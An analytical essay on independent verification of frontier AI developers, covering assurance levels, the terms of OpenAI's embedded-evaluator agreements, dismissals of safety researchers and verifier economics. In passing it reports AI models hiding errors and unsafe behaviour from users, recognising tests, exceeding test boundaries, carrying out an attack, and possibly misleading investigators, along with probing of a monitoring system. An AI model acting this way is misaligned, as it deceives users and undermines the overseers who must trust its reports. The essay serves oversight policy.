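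At AAL-3, the verifier assumes even less and covers the full range of relevant systems, working practices and risks. AAL-4 requires continuous verification that can rule out any important deception by the developer. Neither level is feasible yet.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. At AAL-1, a verifier might test the monitor on records that the developer selected. At AAL-2, it might choose the records itself and interview the people who respond to alerts. At AAL-3, it might compare the records with the developer's use of computing power to look for agents that leave no records. At AAL-4, it would also have to establish that the developer had no hidden computers and had not falsified the figures, and it would have to keep checking.

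More time inside the company doesn't raise the level by itself, because a verifier could spend a year reading documents the developer picked. A conclusion can also go out of date within days or weeks as models and software change. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change. Verifiers could periodically examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and use automated checks for software that changes every day.

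### What a contract has to settle

The contract has to specify which models the verifier can examine. Outside testers have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Earlier checkpoints and records of internal use give the verifier evidence to compare with the test results.

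Training data can show why a model does well on a test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gives the example of a test of whether a model resists being shut down. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, he said a verifier needs the training data and evaluation logs to tell whether the developer trained the model to pass that test. Without them, a verifier could not tell a model that had learned the test from a safe one.

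Employees can tell a verifier which records to ask for. Their internal messages may also show that somebody warned about a problem months before it appeared in an official report. But messages contain much unrelated private material, so the contract has to specify which channels the verifier can search and what it may copy.

When an investigation has a fixed end date, the developer can limit it by responding slowly. If a verifier has six weeks and spends two of them waiting for records, it loses a third of its time even if the developer never formally refuses a request. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents. It also recommends that developers grant any further request for information unless they give the verifier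 a specific reason for refusing.

Charnock and colleagues would let the developer see a draft before publication and remove a narrow range of sensitive information. The verifier would keep control of the text and tell readers whether the removals affected its conclusions. The developer would then publish its plan for acting on the recommendations. If the developer ignored a serious concern, the verifier could raise it with the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually with a government.

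A contract also needs a rule on termination. If the developer can end the work at any time without giving a reason, a verifier that has just found something embarrassing may never get to confirm it. The contract could require the developer to give notice and written reasons, and let the verifier publish what it has already established.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Apollo and Transluce published accounts of their own terms. thezvi quotes OpenAI's descriptions of METR's and Goodfire's work. In the table, "not stated" means those descriptions don't mention the point.

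| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert human control | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models' internal workings during training |
| Duration | Four months | Not stated | Six weeks | Not stated |
| Access to staff | Authorised employees | Not stated | Researchers who can give context | Not stated |
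| What OpenAI can redact | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Trade secrets and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings after redaction | A report on released models only | Findings as the work progresses |

Apollo Research has the widest brief. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for subversion in training, tests and internal use. Training is a sensible place to look because OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself during training, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

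Apollo can run its own queries on intermediate checkpoints and read the relevant code and training results. OpenAI can withhold material because of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the material looks bad. OpenAI also chooses which of its employees Apollo can speak to, and Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported.

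Apollo can publish what an employee says in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that somebody switched off a monitor for two days. Apollo could report this if it found a two-day gap in the records. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI against a mistaken employee, but it also lets the company keep a true statement out of the report when the conversation is the only evidence.

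Apollo's work may turn out narrower than the announcement suggested. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo could find nothing wrong and still be unable to say that the rest of the training was safe. But this is a short second-hand account from early in a four-month pilot, and the scope could change.

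METR will assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards that shape its later behaviour. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, sample from checkpoints and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is smaller than the broad survey METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The two organisations have agreed in principle on a separate, wider test of OpenAI's monitors, but have not yet agreed on its scope.

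Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating to earn rewards. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will have access from early December to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also have access to safety documents and many records of past training and tests. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

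Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. This is a serious restriction, since internal models carried out the Hugging Face attack. The full findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across the company. Transluce can also raise disputes directly with the committee. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, sits on the committee, according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He has the expertise to understand a technical warning. But customers, insurers and competitors' employees will not see the full findings.

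Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This could well make the models safer, but a report written to help the developer gives outsiders less assurance. thezvi says the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though a company that might receive another offer has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

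Public information about payment is incomplete. Transluce accepts no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR's general policy is to accept free computing but no other compensation. The descriptions of Apollo's and Goodfire's assignments that thezvi quotes don't mention a fee. According to the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI's earlier policy was to give outside assessors money or subsidised computing regardless of the results.

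### Altman's promise and the Forum's conditions

In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale pointed out that none of the four can read Slack, where OpenAI's employees message one another. She added that an outsider needs to talk to staff because "they tell you what you're missing".

"Employee-like" access is also a vague promise, since it could mean the access given to a new member of the sales team. The AI Evaluator Forum set a clearer standard in its open letter of 18 September. The Forum asks for the same access to systems, data, tools and offices that senior employees have when they do comparable risk assessments, and for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. The only exceptions are to protect the data of customers and other outsiders. An arrangement that lists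 authorised employees and brings OpenAI into any other substantive conversation falls well short of this standard.

OpenAI comes closer to meeting some of the Forum's other conditions. It has hired several organisations with different skills, Transluce has editorial control of its report, and both Apollo and Transluce can describe the limits on their work. The Forum also wants evaluators to have direct access to the developer's board, which Transluce has through the committee.

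The Forum would let a developer remove information only to protect trade secrets, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety, and only for a limited time. Apollo's protection against redacting bad news is similar in spirit. Transluce's agreement, by contrast, lets OpenAI ask to remove "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything Transluce learns inside the company, though OpenAI may use this right sparingly.

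The Forum also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits over unflattering findings. The terms Transluce has published contain no such protection and no rule on ending the assessment early. Because Transluce takes no fee, OpenAI can't punish it by withholding payment. But OpenAI could cancel the follow-up planned for early 2027, which is supposed to last about eight weeks and give Transluce broader access.

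All four agreements seem closest to AAL-1. Transluce's is the clearest case, because Transluce will spend six weeks on one set of tests and OpenAI decides what else it can see. METR will examine much more than a tester with remote access to a finished model could, but only for a single training run. Apollo's assessment has some features of AAL-2, since it draws on training records and evidence of internal use. But it still depends on OpenAI to choose the employees and withhold material honestly, and it covers only one type of danger. Goodfire's agreement is hard to place on the scale, because Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models.

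Even combined, the four assessments wouldn't reach AAL-2, because they cover only how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. They don't examine how well OpenAI protects its models from theft, how it decides on releases or, as thezvi notes, whether it keeps its own safety commitments.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic hosted an embedded evaluator before OpenAI did. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Even one skilled person with good access can therefore find problems a developer has missed. The pilot did not cover Anthropic's other safety practices.

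Dario Amodei's September pledge was more ambitious. He described embedded evaluators as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices, and committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement. Accenture's staff, paid by Anthropic, have since started work. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the terms on internal messages, interviews, redactions or how either side can end the work. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether Accenture has better access than OpenAI's four assessors.

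Uneven disclosure also makes comparisons between the companies a little unfair. Critics can list the faults in OpenAI's agreements because Apollo and Transluce published the terms. They have less to object to when a developer's evaluator discloses nothing, which is another reason to make disclosing the terms compulsory.

### Why developers limit access

Security is the developers' strongest argument. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners, in which models went beyond the boundaries of their tests. Some of these tests deliberately use weakened safeguards, so a tester's mistake can harm other people. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can protect sensitive systems better when verifiers work in its offices than remotely. The risk is therefore a good reason to make verifiers use the developer's own computers under supervision, but a weaker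 reason to stop them from asking about a second training run.

Trade secrets are harder to protect on site, because visitors overhear and read things unrelated to their assignment. A verifier may also examine a developer's competitors, as METR has done with OpenAI and Anthropic, and an evaluator can't forget a useful training method when moving from one to the other. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping verifiers away from unrelated projects, limiting what they take out of the building and making them wait before they accept a job with a competitor. Some risk will remain, and a developer can reasonably refuse to show a secret that is irrelevant to safety.

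Developers also worry about what a verifier might reveal in court. California sued OpenAI in the week it announced the four agreements, according to ITPro. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A company facing a lawsuit may want to know about every conversation its staff have with outsiders, since notes of them could become evidence. That caution is reasonable, but the public has an interest in the information coming out. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on what happens when a court orders a verifier to hand over information.

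Finally, OpenAI argues that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. But the Forum had already published its AEF-1 standard, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio had started to use it. OpenAI could have adopted those terms and explained any exceptions.

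Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, or let it set different terms for each of them. The objection to OpenAI's final say is stronger, because some variation in terms is sensible when, for example, METR and Goodfire need different data. But no technical difference justifies giving OpenAI broader grounds for redacting Transluce's report than Apollo's.

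Apollo had asked for more in late September, when it called for access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions. Seven weeks later, Apollo announced a pilot with a list of authorised employees. It may have judged that limited access was better than none, which is a reasonable choice for one organisation.

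### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. According to thezvi, OpenAI said the three had shared information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders on safety.

The researchers have focused on OpenAI's treatment of evaluators. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". All three consider the new terms unacceptable because the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

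These accounts are compatible, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be right that the company is retreating from a promise. Outsiders would need to know what the three shared, and with whom, to judge whether the dismissals were fair. But thezvi argues that the dismissals, even if justified, could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

A verifier could learn much less if the developer limits which employees may speak to it and those employees fear dismissal. To take invented figures, suppose ten employees know about a hidden flaw, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning it in a private conversation. If the verifier can talk to all ten, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will mention it. If the developer authorises only three, and fear of dismissal cuts each one's chance of speaking to 5 per cent, the verifier's chance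 of hearing about the flaw falls to 14 per cent. A contract could help by stating what employees may tell a verifier and forbidding the developer to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

### Common terms for every verifier

Verifiers accept weak rights to see and publish information partly because a competitor might accept them instead. Suppose two equally good verifiers want an assignment that is worth $3 million to either of them with strong rights and $2 million with weak ones, counting what they would learn as well as any fee. If both insist on strong rights, the developer picks one at random, so each can expect $1.5 million. If only one insists, it gets nothing and the other gets $2 million. Each therefore does better by accepting weak rights, whatever the other does. But when both accept them, each can expect only $1 million, and the public gets a worse report.

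A supervisor can solve this problem by making minimum terms for access and publication a condition of a verifier's licence. Neither verifier could then offer to see or publish less, and both would be back to an expected $1.5 million. The developer could still choose between them on skill, or the supervisor could assign one.

The supervisor could set common rules on redactions, private interviews, retaliation and termination, while each assignment would list the models and records it covers. The supervisor could also receive every report without redactions, so it could see if a developer had removed a passage merely because it was embarrassing and order the developer to restore it. Otherwise, readers of the public report would have to rely on the verifier's statement that something important was missing.

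OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for the scope of the work, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Shared rules like these save time, and Charnock and colleagues recommend contract templates for the same reason. But when the developer writes the template, each verifier has to argue for every improvement.

Verifiers could write common terms without waiting for a supervisor, and AEF-1 is a start. If competing verifiers agreed to refuse any developer that rejected their terms, however, they could face antitrust problems like those of a pooled fund. Each verifier would be safer deciding for itself and publishing every departure from the standard, as Transluce plans to do. Suppose that in the example, a verifier that took the assignment on weak terms would lose more than $500,000 in reputation because of this disclosure.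 Neither verifier would then gain by giving in first. But if one did so anyway, the other would still do better to follow unless the loss was more than $2 million.

A developer could also avoid the standard by hiring a verifier that has not adopted it. As long as embedded evaluation is voluntary, a developer that finds the common terms too demanding can let its pilots expire and hire nobody. Common terms therefore protect verifiers best when the law also requires developers to give them access.

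## What verification costs and how supply can grow

A right to see a developer's records is useful only to a verifier with enough staff and computing power to make sense of the records. Few verifiers have much of either, although some have recently raised a lot of money.

### Non-profits, start-ups and consultancies

METR employs fewer than 50 people full-time, according to CNBC, and lists about 25 technical staff on its website. Donations provide most of its funding. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR announced about $17 million from a scheme through which donors jointly fund large projects. In 2026, it raised $71 million in commitments.

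METR's $71 million in new commitments might last about three years if it had a staff of 50 and spent as much per person as AVERI, another non-profit. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI, which Miles Brundage co-founded, wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, and had raised $7.5 million when it launched in January 2026. That budget comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including everything from salaries to rent. At that rate, a staff of 50 would cost METR $23 million a year.

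AVERI is a think tank and doesn't plan to become a large auditor. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says it will develop standards, build tools for auditors and run a few pilot audits. No single donor provides most of its money. Its donors include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, both of which want more auditing, and some non-executive employees of frontier developers, whose money METR would refuse.

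Venture capital has gone to firms with more customers. Vals AI, which tests how well models do the work of particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, CNBC reports. In August it raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini. Vals AI says its revenue has grown to eight times its 2025 total. Developers cite its results when they release models, and businesses use them to choose between models.

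Gray Swan, a security firm that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon, has also raised $40 million. According to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*, 11 recent system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, name the firm as an evaluator. Investors are evidently less hesitant than they seemed at Fathom's workshop in February, but they are backing firms that can also sell to ordinary businesses, which have less interest in catastrophic risks. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Vals AI, has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, whose models Vals AI tests.

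Consultancies have the most staff to offer, but their other business with a developer may also give them the most to lose by upsetting it. Accenture, with more than 700,000 employees, could easily assign 50 of them to a developer and could survive losing the work. But in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to sell services based on Anthropic's models, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, that much other business with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture from verifying it.

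### What the Hugging Face investigation used

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best public record of the resources an engagement uses. Three investigators each spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, for a total of 18 working days. At AVERI's cost per person of roughly $2,000 per working day, their time on site cost about $36,000. METR agreed the scope on 29 July and published on 26 August. Even if all three worked on nothing else in those four weeks, the cost would have been only about $125,000.

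Computing cost much more. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript. Reading all of them would take about 72 working years and cost $33 million at AVERI's rate.

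AI agents made the job possible, but they also made mistakes that the investigators had to find. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis, too much for three people to check thoroughly. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. A second model from another developer might have caught some of these errors, but using one would have required more computing and given a competitor's system access to OpenAI's confidential records.

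The $400,000 also leaves out what OpenAI spent. Nine of its researchers answered questions, and its staff assembled new sets of records at METR's request. OpenAI eventually let METR process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit. A verifier with a less helpful client would need more time on site and might still learn less.

The investigation also covered only seven agreed questions, which left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and METR could not run the main model involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that a thorough investigation would need access to every model in the incident and a way to search the training data. Such an investigation might also involve removing some of that data to see how the model's behaviour changes. If that meant retraining a large model, the computing alone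 could cost far more than METR's whole investigation.

Other engagements are smaller. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test OpenAI's monitoring system for three weeks, which would cost about $60,000 in staff time at AVERI's rate. Between March and early November 2026, METR published about ten assessments of developers, from reviews of a single section of a company's report to a study of four companies' internal models. The same staff could not have done ten company-wide audits.

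### Keeping secrets safe

A verifier needs to spend money on security before any developer will trust it with an unreleased model. METR (2026) described two incidents that show why. In one, in March, attackers found a researcher's poorly protected app and stole a key that gave access to public models. They used about $600,000 worth of METR's free credits in three weeks, 50% more than the Hugging Face investigation used. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often use huge amounts of computing and because nobody had to pay a bill.

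In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models tried to break into METR's systems and trick its staff. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. It also learned of a flaw in a public tool that could have exposed some sensitive records, though it found no sign that the attackers had read them.

METR has since hired a head of security, planned to add a full-time engineer and bought more help from outside consultants. A verifier with five employees would need many of the same protections, because an unreleased model is just as valuable to a thief whichever verifier has it. Security therefore takes a much larger share of a small verifier's budget than of a large one's.

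### An account for a verifier with 30 staff

The table shows a hypothetical budget for a verifier with 20 evaluators, seven managers and support staff, and three security specialists. These 30 employees cost an average of $300,000 each. The verifier completes six large engagements a year, each using as much computing as the Hugging Face investigation.

| Cost | Per year | Per engagement |
|---|---|---|
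| Evaluators | $6.0 million | $1.00 million |
| Managers and support staff | $2.1 million | $0.35 million |
| Security staff, software and consultants | $1.8 million | $0.30 million |
| Computing | $2.4 million | $0.40 million |
| Insurance | $0.6 million | $0.10 million |
| Offices, travel and legal advice | $2.1 million | $0.35 million |
| Total | $15.0 million | $2.50 million |

The total is $500,000 per employee, close to AVERI's figure. If the verifier charges $3 million per engagement, the fee assumed earlier for a thorough check, it takes in $18 million and has $3 million left after costs.

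Suppose the six engagements come from three developers, two from each, and one developer leaves. Income falls to $12 million. The verifier saves $800,000 on computing, but its other costs don't change, so it loses $2.2 million a year. A $3 million surplus saved from the year before would cover that loss for about 16 months. Without it, the verifier would have to dismiss eight people, more than a quarter of its staff, and might struggle to rehire them when a new client arrived. If six clients bought one engagement each, the verifier could lose one client and still make a small surplus.

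The fee also affects how thorough the verifier can be. In this account, only computing costs rise with each additional engagement, so the verifier has to cover $12.6 million in other costs however many engagements it takes on. The next table shows how many it needs to break even and how much evaluator time it can then give each one.

| Fee | Engagements needed per year | Evaluator time for each |
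|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 21 | 0.95 years |
| $2 million | 8 | 2.5 years |
| $3 million | 5 | 4 years |
| $4 million | 4 | 5 years |

At a fee of $1 million, the verifier can stay in business only by giving each developer less than a quarter of the attention it could give at $3 million. It also needs 21 engagements, more than the FRONTIER Act would probably create for the whole market. A supervisor that lets competition push fees this low should expect even honest verifiers to do superficial checks.

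### Scarce experts

If each of the 20 checks under the FRONTIER Act took as much work as an engagement in the first table, verifiers would need about 100 staff, about 67 of them evaluators. That is a small workforce, but most of the evaluators would need rare skills. Kahn reports that few people combine technical expertise with knowledge of governance, and that developers often hire them away with lucrative offers.

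If the verifier in the example had to triple its evaluators' pay to match those offers, each engagement would cost another $2 million, and a $3 million fee would fall far short of covering it. Donors have helped METR compete for staff. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits their support for recent hires, including researchers from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. But the total supply doesn't grow when one verifier hires from another. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, took part in the Hugging Face investigation as a Redwood Research employee and now appears on METR's staff list.

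Financial auditing employs far more people. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have roughly 1.5 million employees worldwide, although many of them work on tax and consulting. Audit firms hire thousands of graduates each year, start them on routine checks and promote some to judge the difficult cases. AI verifiers have no such career path yet, and a field of 67 evaluators can't train many beginners.

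The wider AI assurance industry is a more obvious place to recruit. In 2024 the UK government counted 524 companies in Britain that supplied AI assurance, with about 12,600 employees, and valued the market at just over £1 billion. But its count covers advice, software and checks for all kinds of AI, such as testing whether a hiring system discriminates. Only 84 of the companies specialised in assurance, and the rest included consultancies and AI companies that sold it alongside other products. It is therefore hard to estimate from these figures how many people could examine an unreleased frontier model.

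Many of those people could still do part of an audit. Brundage suggested to Kahn that verifiers build "dream teams" from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety non-profits and universities. An accountant can check whether managers approved a release as the company's rules require. The team then needs specialists only for tasks such as judging whether a model's advice would really help someone grow a dangerous virus.

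### Professional certification

A certificate would help customers and supervisors recognise competent people, and show students what they need to learn. In 2025 the UK government proposed working towards a professional certification or registration scheme for AI assurance. AVERI also has plans for certification. MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)* lists a regular survey of standards, licences and credentials among the possible projects for researchers training with AVERI.

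Certification works best where people agree on what good practice is. An exam can test whether an auditor knows how to sample records or protect confidential files. It is harder to write a fair exam on detecting deception by a model, because the best methods may soon change. A certificate based on today's methods would need frequent renewal. Brundage calls the Forum's AEF-1 standard an early "bronze standard" and wants a much more detailed "gold standard" for audits.

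Strict certification is meant to improve the supply of verifiers, but it could also shrink it. Someone who has broken into dozens of AI systems may lack a required degree and not want to get one. It would make sense to certify only the person who leads an audit and signs the report, and let that person hire whoever can do the testing.

### Liability and security clearance

A verifier that approves a dangerous model may face a lawsuit after an accident. Financial auditors already run this risk. In 2019 PwC agreed to pay the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation $335 million to settle a claim over its audits of Colonial Bank, which had collapsed in 2009 after a large fraud. A claim that size would exceed 18 years of income for the verifier in the example, so the insurance it buys for $600,000 could cover only a small part.

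The risk of a lawsuit makes verifiers more careful, but it may also keep small ones out of the market. Lawmakers could cap verifiers' liability for honest mistakes but not for reckless or dishonest work. Verifiers also need protection from developers that sue over unfavourable reports, and Brundage wants legal safe harbours for auditors who find things companies don't want to hear. Unlike a safe harbour for developers, this would encourage auditors to look harder.

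Tests for weapons risks add the problem of security clearance. An American company can't apply for clearance to handle classified information unless a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. Its staff normally have to be US citizens. The process can take many months, which favours defence contractors and large consultancies that have already been through it. The government could sponsor a few specialist verifiers before they have a client.

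### Grants, shared tools and automated testing

A new verifier has to pay for staff and security before it can win a licence or its first client. If a ten-person verifier costs $5 million a year and needs a year to get started, a $5 million grant would let it reach the market without promising investors rapid growth. The UK government has announced an £11 million fund for innovation in AI assurance. Grants like these can get a verifier through its first year, but can't sustain it if too few clients buy checks. After that, a legal duty to buy checks, or a pooled fund that commits to buying them for several years, would matter more than grants.

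Shared tools lower every verifier's startup costs. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests, for free, and at least one government unit uses it. Sean McGregor of AVERI has published BenchRisk, which assesses how reliable a test is. An auditor could apply it to a developer's private tests and report on their quality without revealing the data. If three verifiers would each have spent $2 million building similar software, sharing one version saves $4 million. But if the shared software has a flaw, all three may miss the same problem, and so could a back-check that uses it.

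Automated testing could let the same experts do still more engagements. Suppose AI agents halve the evaluator time for each engagement but double the computing cost, to $800,000. If the verifier still does six engagements a year, it saves only $100,000 on each. But its 20 evaluators can now do 12 a year, and spreading its other costs over more engagements brings the cost of each down from $2.5 million to $1.85 million. Automation does more to relieve the shortage of experts than to cut the cost of any one engagement, and it saves much less if people have to redo the agents' work.

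An AI agent can run the same 10,000 questions on every new checkpoint and flag changes for a person to examine. It is less reliable at deciding what a strange transcript means, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. A verifier that replaced most of its evaluators with agents would also have fewer people able to notice when the agents were wrong.

### A few large firms

These costs favour large firms, which can spread the cost of security over more clients, survive a lawsuit and wait for a clearance. Financial audit shows how concentrated such a market can become. The US Government Accountability Office found that the Big Four audited 98 per cent of American listed companies with revenue above $1 billion in 2006. There had been five such firms until Arthur Andersen collapsed.

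The frontier market could become just as concentrated even if no firm grew large. Three verifiers like the one in the example could do nearly all of the 20 federal checks, and if automation doubled their capacity, two would be enough. If a supervisor wanted ten verifiers, most of them would need other business.

Verifiers could earn income by testing AI systems for banks, hospitals and other companies, as Vals AI and Gray Swan already do. But their frontier work could suffer if that testing were more profitable, because the scarce experts would go where they were paid most.

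Supervisors could also license verifiers for particular tests. A ten-person biology laboratory could then examine weapons risks without also having to audit a developer's finances, security and management. This would keep some specialists in the market even if a consultancy led most audits. But a developer would have to give several organisations access, each with its own security risks, and somebody would have to check that their assignments together covered everything required.

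Consultancies may buy the specialist firms, as Accenture did with the British firm Faculty. The evaluators might get better security and steadier jobs, but their new owner might also sell software built on the models they examine. A supervisor should therefore review a verifier's licence whenever the firm changes owner, because the sale may end its independence.
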